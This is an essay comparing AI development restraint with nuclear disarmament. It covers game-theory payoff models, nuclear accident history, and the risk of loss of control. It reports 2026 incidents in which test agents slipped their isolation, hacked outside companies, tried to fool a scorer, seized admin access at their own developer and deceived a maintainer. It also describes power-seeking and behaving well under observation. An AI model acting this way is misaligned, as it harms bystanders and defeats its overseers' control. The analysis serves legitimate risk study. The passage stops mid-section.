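# Does a danger shared by its builder make AI restraint more rational than nuclear disarmament?

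## The nuclear disarmament dilemma and its use in arguments about AI

Unilateral nuclear disarmament means giving up nuclear weapons without waiting for rivals to give up theirs. Peace movements have campaigned for it since the 1950s, especially in the United Kingdom. Governments with nuclear-armed enemies have mostly rejected it, arguing that a state that disarms alone puts itself at the mercy of one that has not.

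The same reasoning now appears in arguments about artificial intelligence. Companies in the United States and China are competing to build more capable systems, and some of the people involved expect this to lead to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. Many of them also fear a loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in a way they cannot reverse. When someone proposes that one company or country should stop, a common reply is that the others would carry on, so whoever stopped would give up the lead for nothing. This is an argument against unilateral restraint, which is holding back while a rival may carry on. It does not settle whether mutual restraint, with both sides holding back, would be better for everyone.

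### Why a state would not disarm alone

If one of two hostile nuclear states dismantles its arsenal, it remains at least as exposed to its rival's missiles as before. It also loses its second strike, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. The rival no longer has to fear that attacking would lead to the ruin of its own cities. It may not even have to attack, since a threat that the other side cannot answer is often enough.

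Most of the case against disarming alone is that a state would give up its own weapons while other states' weapons still endangered it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American foreign-policy institute, listed Russia, North Korea, Pakistan, Israel and several allies of the United States as states that feel too threatened to consider giving up their deterrent. It added that leaders expect disarming alone to destroy them politically. This is a separate obstacle, because a president who accepted the strategic case for disarming might still refuse for fear of losing office.

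### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists' standard model of this predicament is the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied it in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, which had recruited mathematicians to work on military strategy, and they had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker came up with the story that made it famous. Two accomplices sit in separate cells, and a prosecutor offers each the same deal. If only one confesses, he goes free and his partner serves a long sentence. If both confess, both get a moderate sentence, and if both stay silent, both get a token one.

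The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines the game by four payoffs. A prisoner "cooperates" by staying silent and "defects" by confessing. In the military case, a country cooperates by remaining unarmed and defects by arming.

- R, the reward, is what each player gets if both cooperate.
- T, the temptation, is what a player gets by defecting against one who cooperates.
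- S, the sucker's payoff, is what a player gets by cooperating against one who defects.
- P, the punishment, is what each player gets if both defect.

A prisoner's dilemma is any game in which T > R > P > S. If the other player cooperates, defecting yields T and cooperating yields R, so defecting is better. If the other player defects, defecting yields P and cooperating yields S, so defecting is still better. Defection therefore "dominates", meaning that it is the better choice whatever the other player does. This is a dilemma because R > P, so two players who each follow their own interest end up worse off than if both had cooperated.

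*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a philosophy teacher's 2026 post on the online forum LessWrong, assigns payoffs to the nuclear version. A state loses 1 by building an arsenal. If its rival has no nuclear weapons, it can then take 2 from the rival, so the armed state ends at +1 and the rival at −2. If both build, the result is a standoff in which neither can take anything and each ends at −1. In the table, state A's payoff comes first in each cell.

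| | B stays unarmed | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays unarmed** | 0, 0 | −2, +1 |
| **A arms** | +1, −2 | −1, −1 |

Here T is +1, R is 0, P is −1 and S is −2, which is the order the definition requires. Disarmament starts from the bottom right-hand cell, where both states are armed. If A disarms alone, its payoff falls from −1 to −2, but if both disarm, each state's payoff rises from −1 to 0. Both states would prefer mutual disarmament, in the top left-hand cell, but neither will disarm alone. A disarmament treaty would not be safe even after both had disarmed, because either state could raise its payoff from 0 to +1 by secretly rearming. The philosopher David Gauthier, who also gives the disarmament problem this form, adds that a state may disarm alone because it wrongly expected the other to disarm too.

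The numbers are illustrative, and the argument for defecting depends only on their order. When the game is about disarming rather than arming, a state has already spent the money to build its arsenal, so the 1 subtracted for being armed must represent a continuing burden, such as upkeep or the risk of an unintended war. Without that burden, both states would be at 0 in the standoff, and disarming together would gain them nothing.

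Some philosophers attacked the orthodox view over the size of that continuing risk. Jefferson McMahan (1986), in *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, argued that deterrence made Soviet domination unlikely but carried a significant chance of nuclear war, even within thirty years or so, from causes including false alarms and growing incentives to strike first. He held that nuclear war would be far worse than Soviet domination, and that American disarmament would not raise the chance of domination by much more than it lowered the chance of war. He concluded that unilateral disarmament, combined with a non-nuclear defence, was better than the deterrence policy of the day, though a much smaller arsenal might be better still. Douglas Lackey made a similar comparison in *Immoral Risks*. By his utilitarian reckoning, deterrence was justified only if a two-sided nuclear war under it was more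 than fifteen times less likely than a one-sided attack on a disarmed country, and he did not believe that it was.

McMahan counted the interests of people everywhere and of future generations, so his argument is a moral one and does not show that a selfish state should disarm. But a selfish state could reach the same conclusion if it judged life in an armed standoff to be more dangerous than life without weapons. It would then rank S above P, and arming would no longer dominate. That ranking has to come from outside the game, from a view about how likely the catastrophe is and how bad the alternative would be.

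### Building a weapon and using it

The table above describes the decision to build. The decision to fire has different payoffs, and people who compare AI with nuclear weapons often conflate the two decisions.

The decision to fire nuclear weapons is stranger than the decision to disarm. Kenny observes in *The Logic of Deterrence* that a state that threatens nuclear attack is threatening to do something it would itself consider mad. Its enemy must then conclude that it is either mad or bluffing, and it is hard to see why such a threat should move anyone. Gauthier treats this as a separate dilemma, a conflict between what a state intends and what it could bring itself to do, whereas the disarmament problem is a conflict between a state's action and the outcome it hopes for.

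The LessWrong post models the decision to fire on three assumptions. Each side can retaliate after an attack. Neither can attack without suffering retaliation. And the side that strikes first destroys some of the weapons that would otherwise hit it. The payoffs then look like this:

| | B refrains | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 0, 0 | −5, −2 |
| **A strikes** | −2, −5 | −4, −4 |

If B refrains, A does better to refrain too, because it gets 0, whereas striking would bring retaliation and leave it with −2. If B strikes, A does better to strike too, because it gets −4 instead of −5. No choice dominates, so A's best choice depends on what it expects B to do.

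This is a stag hunt, named after a story in which two hunters can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch a rabbit alone. In terms of the four payoffs, R > T ≥ P > S. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, R is greater than T, so a player whose partner cooperates does better by cooperating than by defecting. A prisoner's dilemma has one equilibrium, meaning an outcome that neither side can improve on by changing its own choice alone, and that equilibrium is mutual defection. A stag hunt has two, mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and both players prefer the first. Each needs assurance that the other will cooperate, but neither is tempted to cheat, so some authors call it a trust dilemma.

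The two nuclear games are consistent. Refraining is stable in the second table because both states have weapons, and B is deterred by the −2 it would get from A's retaliation. If A disarmed, B would no longer face that loss and could extract what it likes from A, which is the payoff of 2 in the first table. A state can therefore be quite sure that no sane enemy wants a nuclear war and still have reason to keep its own missiles.

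Some opponents of an AI treaty say that building AI cannot be separated from using it. The LessWrong post quotes the commentator Hunter Ash, who argued in 2026 that a state can build nuclear weapons and never use them, and that deterrence depends on this. With artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, he wrote that "making it and 'firing' it are the same action", so nobody can hold such a system in reserve to deter somebody else from using theirs. Ash inferred that the side that stops loses, unless the probability of catastrophe is well above one half. The post accepts much of his description but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. If building is like firing, the second table is the right comparison, and the AI race is also a stag hunt when the risk of losing control is high enough.

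### The analogy in 2026

Ash argued that AI differs from nuclear weapons, but people who doubt that anyone can slow down more often say the two cases are alike. Andreas Kluth's September 2026 column for Bloomberg Opinion, *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, began with J. Robert Oppenheimer's image of America and the Soviet Union as two scorpions in a bottle and paired it with the prisoner's dilemma. Kluth wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic, or the United States and China, would all be safer if they slowed down together, but each must assume that the other could cheat, so it may be safer to keep racing. An opinion piece in the Financial Express the same month similarly argued that each company may prefer a more cautious industry, but none wants to be the only cautious firm in it.

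The comparison also has a technical literature. Philip Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), published by RAND, starts from a single-round prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. In his model, mutual cooperation yields the most economic growth, but in equilibrium each country sabotages the other.

Donald Trump gave the shortest version of the argument on 13 September 2026, a day after Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei had called for slower development. Reporters in Ireland asked Trump whether the industry should slow down or face regulation. According to the Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026), he replied that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins". This may not describe a prisoner's dilemma, although people quote it as if it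 did. It concerns the gap between the payoffs for winning and losing (T and S), and doesn't imply that both countries would be better off if both slowed down. Without that belief, they are in a contest that each side wants to enter, which game theorists call Deadlock.

Even writers who see a dilemma are not always sure which game describes it. Kluth moves from the prisoner's dilemma to Chicken and ends by hoping for a stag hunt. The rational choice depends on the game. In a prisoner's dilemma, a rational player defects whatever the other does, while in a stag hunt the player does what the other does. In Chicken, two drivers race towards each other, and the worst result for both comes when neither swerves. A driver who is certain that the other will not swerve should therefore swerve, which makes restraint the rational response to a rival who shows none. This reasoning may not carry over to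 AI, because a country that stopped building it might not escape the disaster as a driver who swerves escapes the crash.

Another objection applies to the nuclear analogy as a whole, which depends on the danger lying in the rival's weapon. This is true of a nuclear arsenal, whose intended harm falls on an adversary and whose main risk to its owner comes through that adversary's response. An AI that nobody could control would endanger its creator as well as rivals and bystanders. For this reason, Katja Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, doubts that going fast is good even for a selfish racer, and Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman (2025) classify the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma.

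The objection bears on two questions that people can conflate because both have the same answer in the prisoner's dilemma. If the rival holds back, does a shared hazard remove the reason to build alone? If the rival does not hold back, does the hazard still give anyone a reason to stop, when the catastrophe may come from the rival's laboratory?

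## Whom a nuclear arsenal endangers and whom an advanced AI endangers

The argument from shared danger depends on whom each technology endangers. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, argues that a nuclear warhead is aimed at a rival and endangers its owner mainly through the rival's response, while an uncontrolled AI endangers its builder as well as others. This contrast is roughly right, but nuclear weapons have also endangered their owners without any enemy action, and the AI systems that went beyond their limits in 2026 did most of their damage to outsiders.

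### How a nuclear arsenal endangers its owner

A country that deliberately attacks a rival's cities or bases with nuclear weapons may suffer very little unless the rival fires back with whatever weapons it has left. When the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, the only time nuclear weapons have been used in war, Japan had none to retaliate with.

A nuclear arsenal also endangers the people of the state that owns it, even without an enemy attack, because the state has to store the weapons, move them and keep them ready to fire. The US Department of Defense counted 32 serious accidents with American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs, each about 250 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima. One of them went through most of its arming steps as it fell.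 Parker Jones, a safety engineer at the Sandia weapons laboratory, reviewed the accident in 1969 and concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe.

In January 1966 another B-52 collided with its refuelling tanker above the Spanish coast, and seven airmen died. Three of the bomber's four hydrogen bombs came down in and around the village of Palomares. The conventional explosives in two of them went off and contaminated the village and its fields with plutonium. The fourth bomb fell into the sea, and the US Navy took about eleven weeks to recover it. Spain owned none of these weapons, but it had allowed American bombers to refuel in its airspace.

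No nuclear weapon has ever produced a nuclear explosion by accident. If one did, it could devastate a city and spread fallout far beyond it, but it would do far less harm than a nuclear war.

False alarms could have started a war. On 9 November 1979 the computers of the American air defence command showed a massive Soviet missile attack, because data simulating one had got into the live warning system. Officers checked the satellites and radars, which showed no missiles, and called off the alert within minutes. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a real attack would not begin with only five missiles and reported a malfunction. Sunlight on high clouds had apparently triggered the warning.

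A mistake about the other side's intentions can be as dangerous as a faulty sensor. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes an incident on a Soviet submarine near Cuba in October 1962. American warships were dropping low-explosive depth charges to force it to the surface, and the crew, who had lost radio contact, did not know whether a war had started. The captain and the political officer both consented to launching the submarine's nuclear torpedo. Their consent would have been enough on any other Soviet submarine in those waters, but Vasili Arkhipov, who commanded the flotilla, was also on board and persuaded the captain to wait for orders. The story depends heavily on one officer's later recollections, so its details are less certain than those of the two computer alarms.

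In each of these cases, the side that fired by mistake would have been harmed by the other side's retaliation. A state's weapons also make its rival more likely to fire by mistake. Petrov's computers reported an American attack, which was plausible only because the United States had missiles. A state that disarms alone therefore removes the risk that it launches in error and one reason its rival might do so, but not the risk that the rival deliberately attacks or threatens to attack.

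An arsenal also makes its owner a target. The United States keeps several hundred missile silos in Montana, North Dakota, Wyoming and neighbouring states. An enemy planning a first strike would want to destroy those missiles before they could be launched, which gives it a reason to bomb places it would otherwise ignore. Some defenders of the silos count this as an advantage, because warheads aimed at Montana cannot also hit New York, though people who live near the silos may disagree. But countries without nuclear weapons are not safe from nuclear attack either. Japan had none when the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945.

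Climate damage is the only way a nuclear attack could ruin the attacker even if nobody fired back. In 1983 a group of American scientists that included Carl Sagan calculated that smoke from burning cities could rise into the stratosphere, block sunlight and cool the Earth enough to destroy harvests, including the attacker's own. Alan Robock and Brian Toon, who later did such calculations with newer climate models, called the result "self-assured destruction". The size of the effect depends on how much soot the fires produce and how high it rises. Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, who modelled a war between India and Pakistan in 2018, found a much smaller effect than Robock and Toon had. If the more pessimistic models are right, a large nuclear attack would endanger the attacker along with everyone else, although merely owning the weapons does not create this danger.

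Owning an arsenal is more dangerous than the phrase "aimed at a rival" suggests. Accidents, mistaken launches and the attention of enemy planners are all part of the continuing burden that the LessWrong post's payoff table represents as a loss of 1. McMahan and Lackey argued, in effect, that people had greatly underestimated this burden. But the phrase is accurate about the worst outcome. An accident with a few bombs could destroy a city, while destroying the whole country would require the rival's missiles or somebody's decision to use nuclear weapons in large numbers.

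### How an AI could harm its builder

An advanced AI might harm its builder even without an enemy or a technical fault, because of how developers make it. They train the system rather than programming its behaviour line by line. The system attempts many tasks, a scoring procedure rates the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more common. The score is a proxy for what the developers want, so the system can learn behaviour that scores well but isn't what they intended.

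OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an old, harmless case in which a program learning to play a boat-racing game got points for hitting targets along the course. It learned to hit the same targets repeatedly and never finished the race. Engineers call this reward hacking, and Hendrycks and colleagues call it proxy gaming. The software ran properly and collected points efficiently, but its designers had wanted it to win races.

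A system can therefore technically work as designed and still be unsafe. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) uses the term "genie behavior" for unsanctioned actions that AI agents take in pursuit of a task. The term also fits the boat, because a genie grants the wish as worded, whatever the person meant. Engineers know that a successful bomb explodes with predictable force where it is sent. It endangers its owner mainly if it goes off at the wrong time. An essay from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven makes this comparison with the Manhattan Project, whose scientists understood their weapon's mechanism well once they had ruled out that it would ignite the atmosphere. The essay argues that building a superintelligence that performs as designed would not be enough to make it safe, because it might pursue the wrong objective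 very competently.

A wrong objective in a weak system is only a nuisance. The argument that it could become a catastrophe has several further steps.

1. A capable system can usually achieve more of its objective, whatever that is, with more computing power and wider access, and without anyone interrupting it. Hendrycks and colleagues say that seeking power might therefore be instrumentally rational for an AI in some cases, meaning useful as a step towards something else.
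2. If its developers would correct the system on noticing this, then behaving well under observation also serves the objective. The developers could see good test results and conclude that they had succeeded.
3. The system runs on its developers' own computers, and they give it access to tools and data because it is useful. The first things within its reach belong to them.
4. If the system can copy itself to machines that the developers do not control, or can disable the means of shutting it down, they can no longer reverse what has happened. From there it could reach rivals and bystanders over ordinary networks.

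An advanced AI could endanger its builder without any adversary acting. Winning the race does not protect the winner, because the first to build such a system is also the first to find out whether they can control it. The builder may have made what the essay calls "a new, superior rival".

People could also lose control by giving it away. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that competition will push companies and armed forces to hand decisions to AI systems, because each fears losing to a rival whose automated decisions are faster. Each transfer might look sensible at the time, but after enough of them, an economy or an army could depend on systems that nobody could switch off or fully understand. This slower process also endangers the builder, and although rivals create the pressure to go along with it, the eventual harm does not come from them.

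Each step in the argument is open to dispute. Developers might find better ways to specify what they want, detect wrong objectives in training, or build a shutdown mechanism that the system cannot reach. The disagreement is partly about how much testing can establish. The bomb's makers could set one off and measure its yield. According to the KU Leuven essay, nobody has defined exactly where superintelligence begins. A system's behaviour below that threshold may not predict its behaviour above it. If so, even a long record of safe operation by weaker systems would leave the builder uncertain about a superintelligent one.

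### Misuse and theft

Many discussions of AI danger mix loss of control with malicious use and theft. Hendrycks and colleagues separate these problems by cause. They treat malicious use as intentional, group leaks and thefts with laboratory accidents as organisational failures, and place the cause of loss of control, which they call "rogue AI", inside the system.

Misuse requires a person who wants the harm. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a religious cult that attacked the Tokyo underground with a nerve agent in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring 5,800. They fear that AI could give such groups weapons they lack the skill to make. They report that in 2022 researchers changed a system designed to find medicines so that it rewarded toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours it had generated 40,000 candidate chemical warfare agents. The system did what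 its users asked, so the danger was misuse rather than loss of control.

A criminal or a rival state can gain that ability through theft. In both cases somebody else's hostile decision harms the builder, much as it would harm the owner of a nuclear arsenal, and the remedies are similar. The builder can guard the system better, restrict who may use it, and threaten to punish attackers. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend restricting access to the most dangerous models. These measures could make a race safer without slowing it. They do little against a danger that comes from the system itself, which is already inside the builder's defenses.

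Misuse can create a shared danger too. A terrorist who released an engineered virus might infect the whole world, including the country whose AI helped design it. Misuse can also overlap with loss of control. A thief might steal a model and then lose control of it, and Hendrycks and colleagues list the deliberate release of uncontrolled AI agents as a form of malicious use. But a builder who prevented every theft and screened every user could still lose control of its own AI, and the argument that AI restraint differs from nuclear disarmament depends on that risk.

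### The incidents of 2026

Until recently, nearly all the evidence for this danger came from theory, games and laboratory experiments. In the summer of 2026, two AI companies and a government institute each reported that AI agents (systems that act on their own over many steps) had attacked real organisations or people while being tested for hacking ability.

The largest case was at OpenAI, which in July was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. The models had fewer safeguards than the company's public products. OpenAI had intended to isolate the agents from the internet and most of them from one another, but they got around both restrictions. Over several days they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained credentials and some private data. Many of the agents were stuck on their tasks. According to OpenAI, 93% of the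 tasks they discussed among themselves during the incident came from the 198, out of 898 in the test, that none of its models had ever solved.

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine what had happened: two from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 that took part in the attack on another company, Hugging Face. The agents' written reasoning suggests that they were trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could make a false solution look genuine. Agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway, although OpenAI also quotes a few that refused.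 The scorer did not contain the check they were trying to defeat, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

This resembles the boat race, but with far more capable agents and a real victim. It also affected the builder, OpenAI. The company says that between 13 and 19 July agents turned back to its own networks and gained full administrator access to a research cluster, a large group of linked computers. Earlier that month their activity had knocked out an internal service. OpenAI noticed on 19 July, almost a week after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. It reported no effect on customer data or on its products.

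The outside researchers cannot confirm the part about OpenAI's own computers. Their agreement with the company covered 26 June to 13 July and excluded the later compromise of its infrastructure. They also had only six days on the premises and did much of their reading with AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. The best evidence from 2026 that an AI can act against its builder therefore comes from OpenAI itself, which had little reason to invent such an embarrassment but may have had reason to play it down.

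OpenAI's first disclosure prompted Anthropic to look through its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but they had internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a contractor. In the most serious incident, a model extracted credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, a model published malicious code that ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic had kept the tests on separate infrastructure with no access to its own sensitive systems.

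Anthropic saw no evidence that any model was pursuing a goal of its own, and judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the match between a system's objectives and its developers' intentions. That judgment is plausible for most of the runs, since the models had a false description of their environment. It is less plausible for the four runs with Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models involved. In all four, the model's reasoning eventually identified the target as real, but this never led the model to stop the attack. The newest model did stop when it reached the same conclusion. Anthropic warns against reading much into three uncontrolled cases, and was arranging for METR to review them.

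The third report, *Incident Report* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to deceive the maintainer of a public software project into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused it. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It found no resulting real-world harm, and no agent tried to break out of the test environment or attack AISI's own systems.

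### Builders and bystanders

The reports support only part of the claim that AI endangers its builder. They show capable systems pursuing a task in ways their operators had not wanted, with no enemy involved. But apart from the intrusion at OpenAI, the people affected were outsiders. Hugging Face had not asked to take part in OpenAI's test. The three organisations in Anthropic's report had no connection with its exercises, and the two that Anthropic had reached had not noticed anything until it told them. In AISI's case, the companies that had built the models were not running the test.

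This weakens the argument from self-interest for dangers of this size. An economist would call most of the damage an externality, meaning harm that an activity does to other people. A selfish company has no more reason to avoid such harm than a factory has to keep a river clean for the towns downstream, unless the law or public anger makes it pay. Hendrycks and colleagues propose making AI developers legally liable for the harm their systems do, which would make them pay for some of it. Even without a court judgment, OpenAI lost engineering time to the incident, and its research was delayed while it paused some of its training. But these losses came from responding to the incident, and a more careless company might have lost less.

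Whether the builder shares the danger also depends on who counts as the builder. For OpenAI, an attack on Hugging Face is damage to another company, but for the US government it is damage at home, because Hugging Face is an American business. A state bears many of the harms that its companies do to one another, so it has a stronger selfish reason for caution than any one of them. But it may still care little about damage abroad.

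None of this refutes the claim about superintelligence, because the share of the harm that falls on outsiders probably depends on how large the harm is. An agent that steals a database hurts the database's owner. A system that permanently escaped human control and could overpower any government would endanger the head of the company that built it as much as anyone else. Disasters between these extremes, such as the failure of hospital networks or power grids, could kill many people in some countries and leave the builder's country mostly intact. The people building an AI could consider the risk of such a disaster acceptable even if it endangered half the world.

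### Whether catastrophic loss of control is a real prospect

People disagree about whether the events of July count as a loss of control. The Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who said in November 2026 that agents had taken over "a big chunk" of OpenAI's computing infrastructure. OpenAI mentions administrator access to one research cluster and says it began stopping the runs on the day its monitoring raised the alarm. A United Nations scientific panel describes loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. By that description, OpenAI may have lost control for several days, but it did not if the term also requires that the operators cannot reverse the situation.

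A sceptic can accept everything in the three reports and still regard catastrophe as unproven. All the incidents happened during hacking tests that lacked some of the usual safeguards. OpenAI later found that adding the instructions and software that surround its public product could cut its agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure in such tests more than a hundredfold. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is elsewhere, or how far the agents reasoned as if the exercise were fictional. OpenAI's agents interfered with one another and gained nothing. Above all, the people in charge were able to stop the runs.

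Some of the evaluators closest to the evidence also consider the immediate danger low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. That threshold matters because the argument for catastrophe concerns systems more capable than today's, and AI that speeds up AI research could bring them sooner.

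Those who are more worried take little reassurance from a string of failures that people managed to stop. AISI wrote that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, which might not hold against a more capable agent. OpenAI called its incident a "warning shot". In a personal post for the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the outside investigators called it a major warning shot that might be the last one we get. The worry is that a system capable of causing a catastrophe may also be able to avoid giving an obvious warning first.

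The 2026 evidence bears much more on the early steps of the argument than on the last. Training can produce systems that pursue a score by means their developers would forbid. Such systems can gain access that nobody meant to give them, and according to OpenAI, they can use it against their own developer. No one has seen a system keep that access against a determined effort to remove it, which a catastrophe would require. A government weighing disarmament knows what its rival's weapons would do to its cities, but one deciding whether to stop building AI has to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened. Two governments could read the same reports and reach very different estimates.

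## If the rival holds back: how a shared danger removes the temptation to build alone

Suppose one of two competing states has stopped trying to build superintelligence, and the other knows it. In the nuclear payoff table, the second state would gain by arming. With AI, it also has to consider the chance that its own system escapes control. If that chance is high enough, or the result bad enough, even a selfish state would do better not to build superintelligence.

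### The crossover

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a small model of this. Its author, who writes on LessWrong as Ikaxas, posted it in late July or early August 2026 in reply to Hunter Ash and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Aschenbrenner had argued in 2024 that arms control would be very unstable close to superintelligence, because each side would be tempted to break out of an agreement and would fear that the other was about to.

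In the model, the first superintelligence settles everything. If its builder keeps control of it, no later system can do serious harm, and if its builder loses control, no later system can repair the damage. The decision to build alone then depends on three quantities:

- p is the probability that the builder loses control.
- W is the value of winning, which means building first and keeping control.
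- D is the cost of the catastrophe to each side, written here as a positive number.

If neither side builds, both get 0. A side that builds alone gets W with probability 1 − p and loses D with probability p, so its expected payoff is

(1 − p)W − pD

Building alone beats holding back only if this is greater than 0. Rearranging gives the crossover:

p < W / (W + D)

When p is above this value, the temptation T is lower than the reward R, so a state whose rival holds back does better by holding back too.

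The crossover is 50% if the catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is ninety-nine times as bad. Ash's claim that the probability of catastrophe must be well above one half is therefore right only for someone who thinks the catastrophe is no worse than winning is good. Ikaxas considers a ratio of nine conservative and ninety-nine plausible, because the catastrophe would end human control of the future and probably kill everyone.

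The formula leaves out how bad it would be to lose the race, because a state whose rival is holding back cannot lose to that rival. It only has to compare the possible results of building, which are winning and catastrophe, with the present situation. Ikaxas makes this point against Ash, whose argument relies on the horror of coming second. However bad losing would be, it cannot turn the stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma.

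### A worked example

In this illustration, winning is worth +1, losing −1 and the catastrophe −9, and each side is equally likely to be first if both build. If p is 5%, building alone yields 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 9 = +0.5. If p is 20%, it yields 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1.0. The table gives one side's payoff in all four cases.

| What the two sides do | p = 5% | p = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| This side builds alone (T) | +0.5 | −1.0 |
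| Neither builds (R) | 0 | 0 |
| Both build (P) | −0.45 | −1.8 |
| Only the rival builds (S) | −1.4 | −2.6 |

When the probability of losing control is 5%, the order is T > R > P > S, a prisoner's dilemma. At 20%, it is R > T > P > S, a stag hunt. The states are equally selfish and the prize is the same size in both columns, so the higher probability alone changes the order.

If losing were less bad than winning is good, there would be a third possibility at very low risk, called Deadlock, in which both sides prefer racing to mutual restraint. With losing at −0.5, this would happen whenever p was below about 2.7%. Trump's remark about winning AI seems to describe this game.

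### What the builder expects to gain

Ikaxas argues that the people in charge already believe the risk is high enough for an agreement. Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put it at 10% or more, Sam Altman of OpenAI has said it is "not zero", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has called it probably non-negligible. But whether these estimates are high enough depends on D/W. Someone who puts the risk at exactly 10% is still tempted to build alone unless he thinks the catastrophe is more than nine times as bad as winning is good.

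Some people may value winning far more than that. One reader of the post objected that building superintelligence quickly could allow an ageing decision-maker to live more or less for ever instead of dying. Ikaxas replied that governments do not consider life extension in these decisions, though the heads of AI companies might. If so, a company and its government could agree on the probability of catastrophe and still be in different games, because they value winning differently.

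A further objection is that Ikaxas uses the same p whether one side builds or both do. The probabilities that company heads quote presumably describe the current race between several companies. A state whose rival had really stopped could spend years on safety. If this cut the risk from 20% to 5%, building alone would again yield +0.5 in the worked example, and the temptation would return. A state that was secretly breaking an agreement might not get those years, since it would want to finish before anyone found out. Still, a shared danger removes the temptation only if the danger remains large for a builder who takes care.

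### Why a decisive weapon would be dangerous to own

People who want their own country to race usually assume that a state with superintelligence could overpower any state without it. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) grant this assumption for the sake of argument. They also grant that states understand what superintelligence could do and care above all about survival. They call their argument an internal critique because it starts from the racers' own premises and concludes that the race defeats its purpose.

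A decisive system would have to overcome the armed forces of every great power, including their nuclear deterrents, so it could also overcome those of the country that built it. If the builder lost control of the system, that country would face the threat it had hoped to pose to others. In Ikaxas's model, any increase in the system's power that raises W also raises D.

Katzke and Futerman argue that the same assumption raises p. If AI improved gradually, rivals could keep up, or see the danger coming and interfere, and nobody would get a decisive lead. A lead is therefore likely to be decisive only if capabilities improve extremely fast, perhaps because AI systems have taken over AI research. Engineers would then have little time to check whether their control methods still worked on the new system, and a race would make this worse by drawing money and staff away from the checking.

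The argument about severity is the stronger of the two because it follows almost directly from the meaning of "decisive". The argument about probability shows only that a fast leap is riskier than slow progress. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, and the risk could rise a lot and still be below the crossover. Their critique also doesn't apply to someone who expects superintelligence to be very useful but not decisive, although that person has less reason to race.

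Whether the danger deters a state from building alone depends heavily on what the state wants. *The Manhattan Trap* assumes that states want security rather than dominance. If the rival has stopped, such a state is already safe from the rival's AI, and winning would add little to its security. W is therefore small, and even a slight risk of catastrophe is enough to deter it. A state that wants to dominate others has a larger W and a higher crossover. *The Manhattan Trap* itself quotes Amodei, who in 2024 called on democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". A rival could reasonably doubt that a country with this aim would be content with safety.

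They describe two other dangers to the builder. A rival that expected to lose everything might attack the builder's data centres before the project was finished, and whoever controlled a decisive system could use it to overthrow the builder's own government. Citizens have good reason to fear the second danger, but the leader who would gain the power may not see it as a drawback.

### When restraint means going more slowly

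In Ikaxas's model, a state that holds back gives up the prize entirely. Governments are more likely to consider slowing down than stopping, which makes the temptation smaller. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, RAND, 2025) models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. Exactly one country develops AGI and gets a payoff of A. The other gets B, which is smaller but still positive because the technology spreads.

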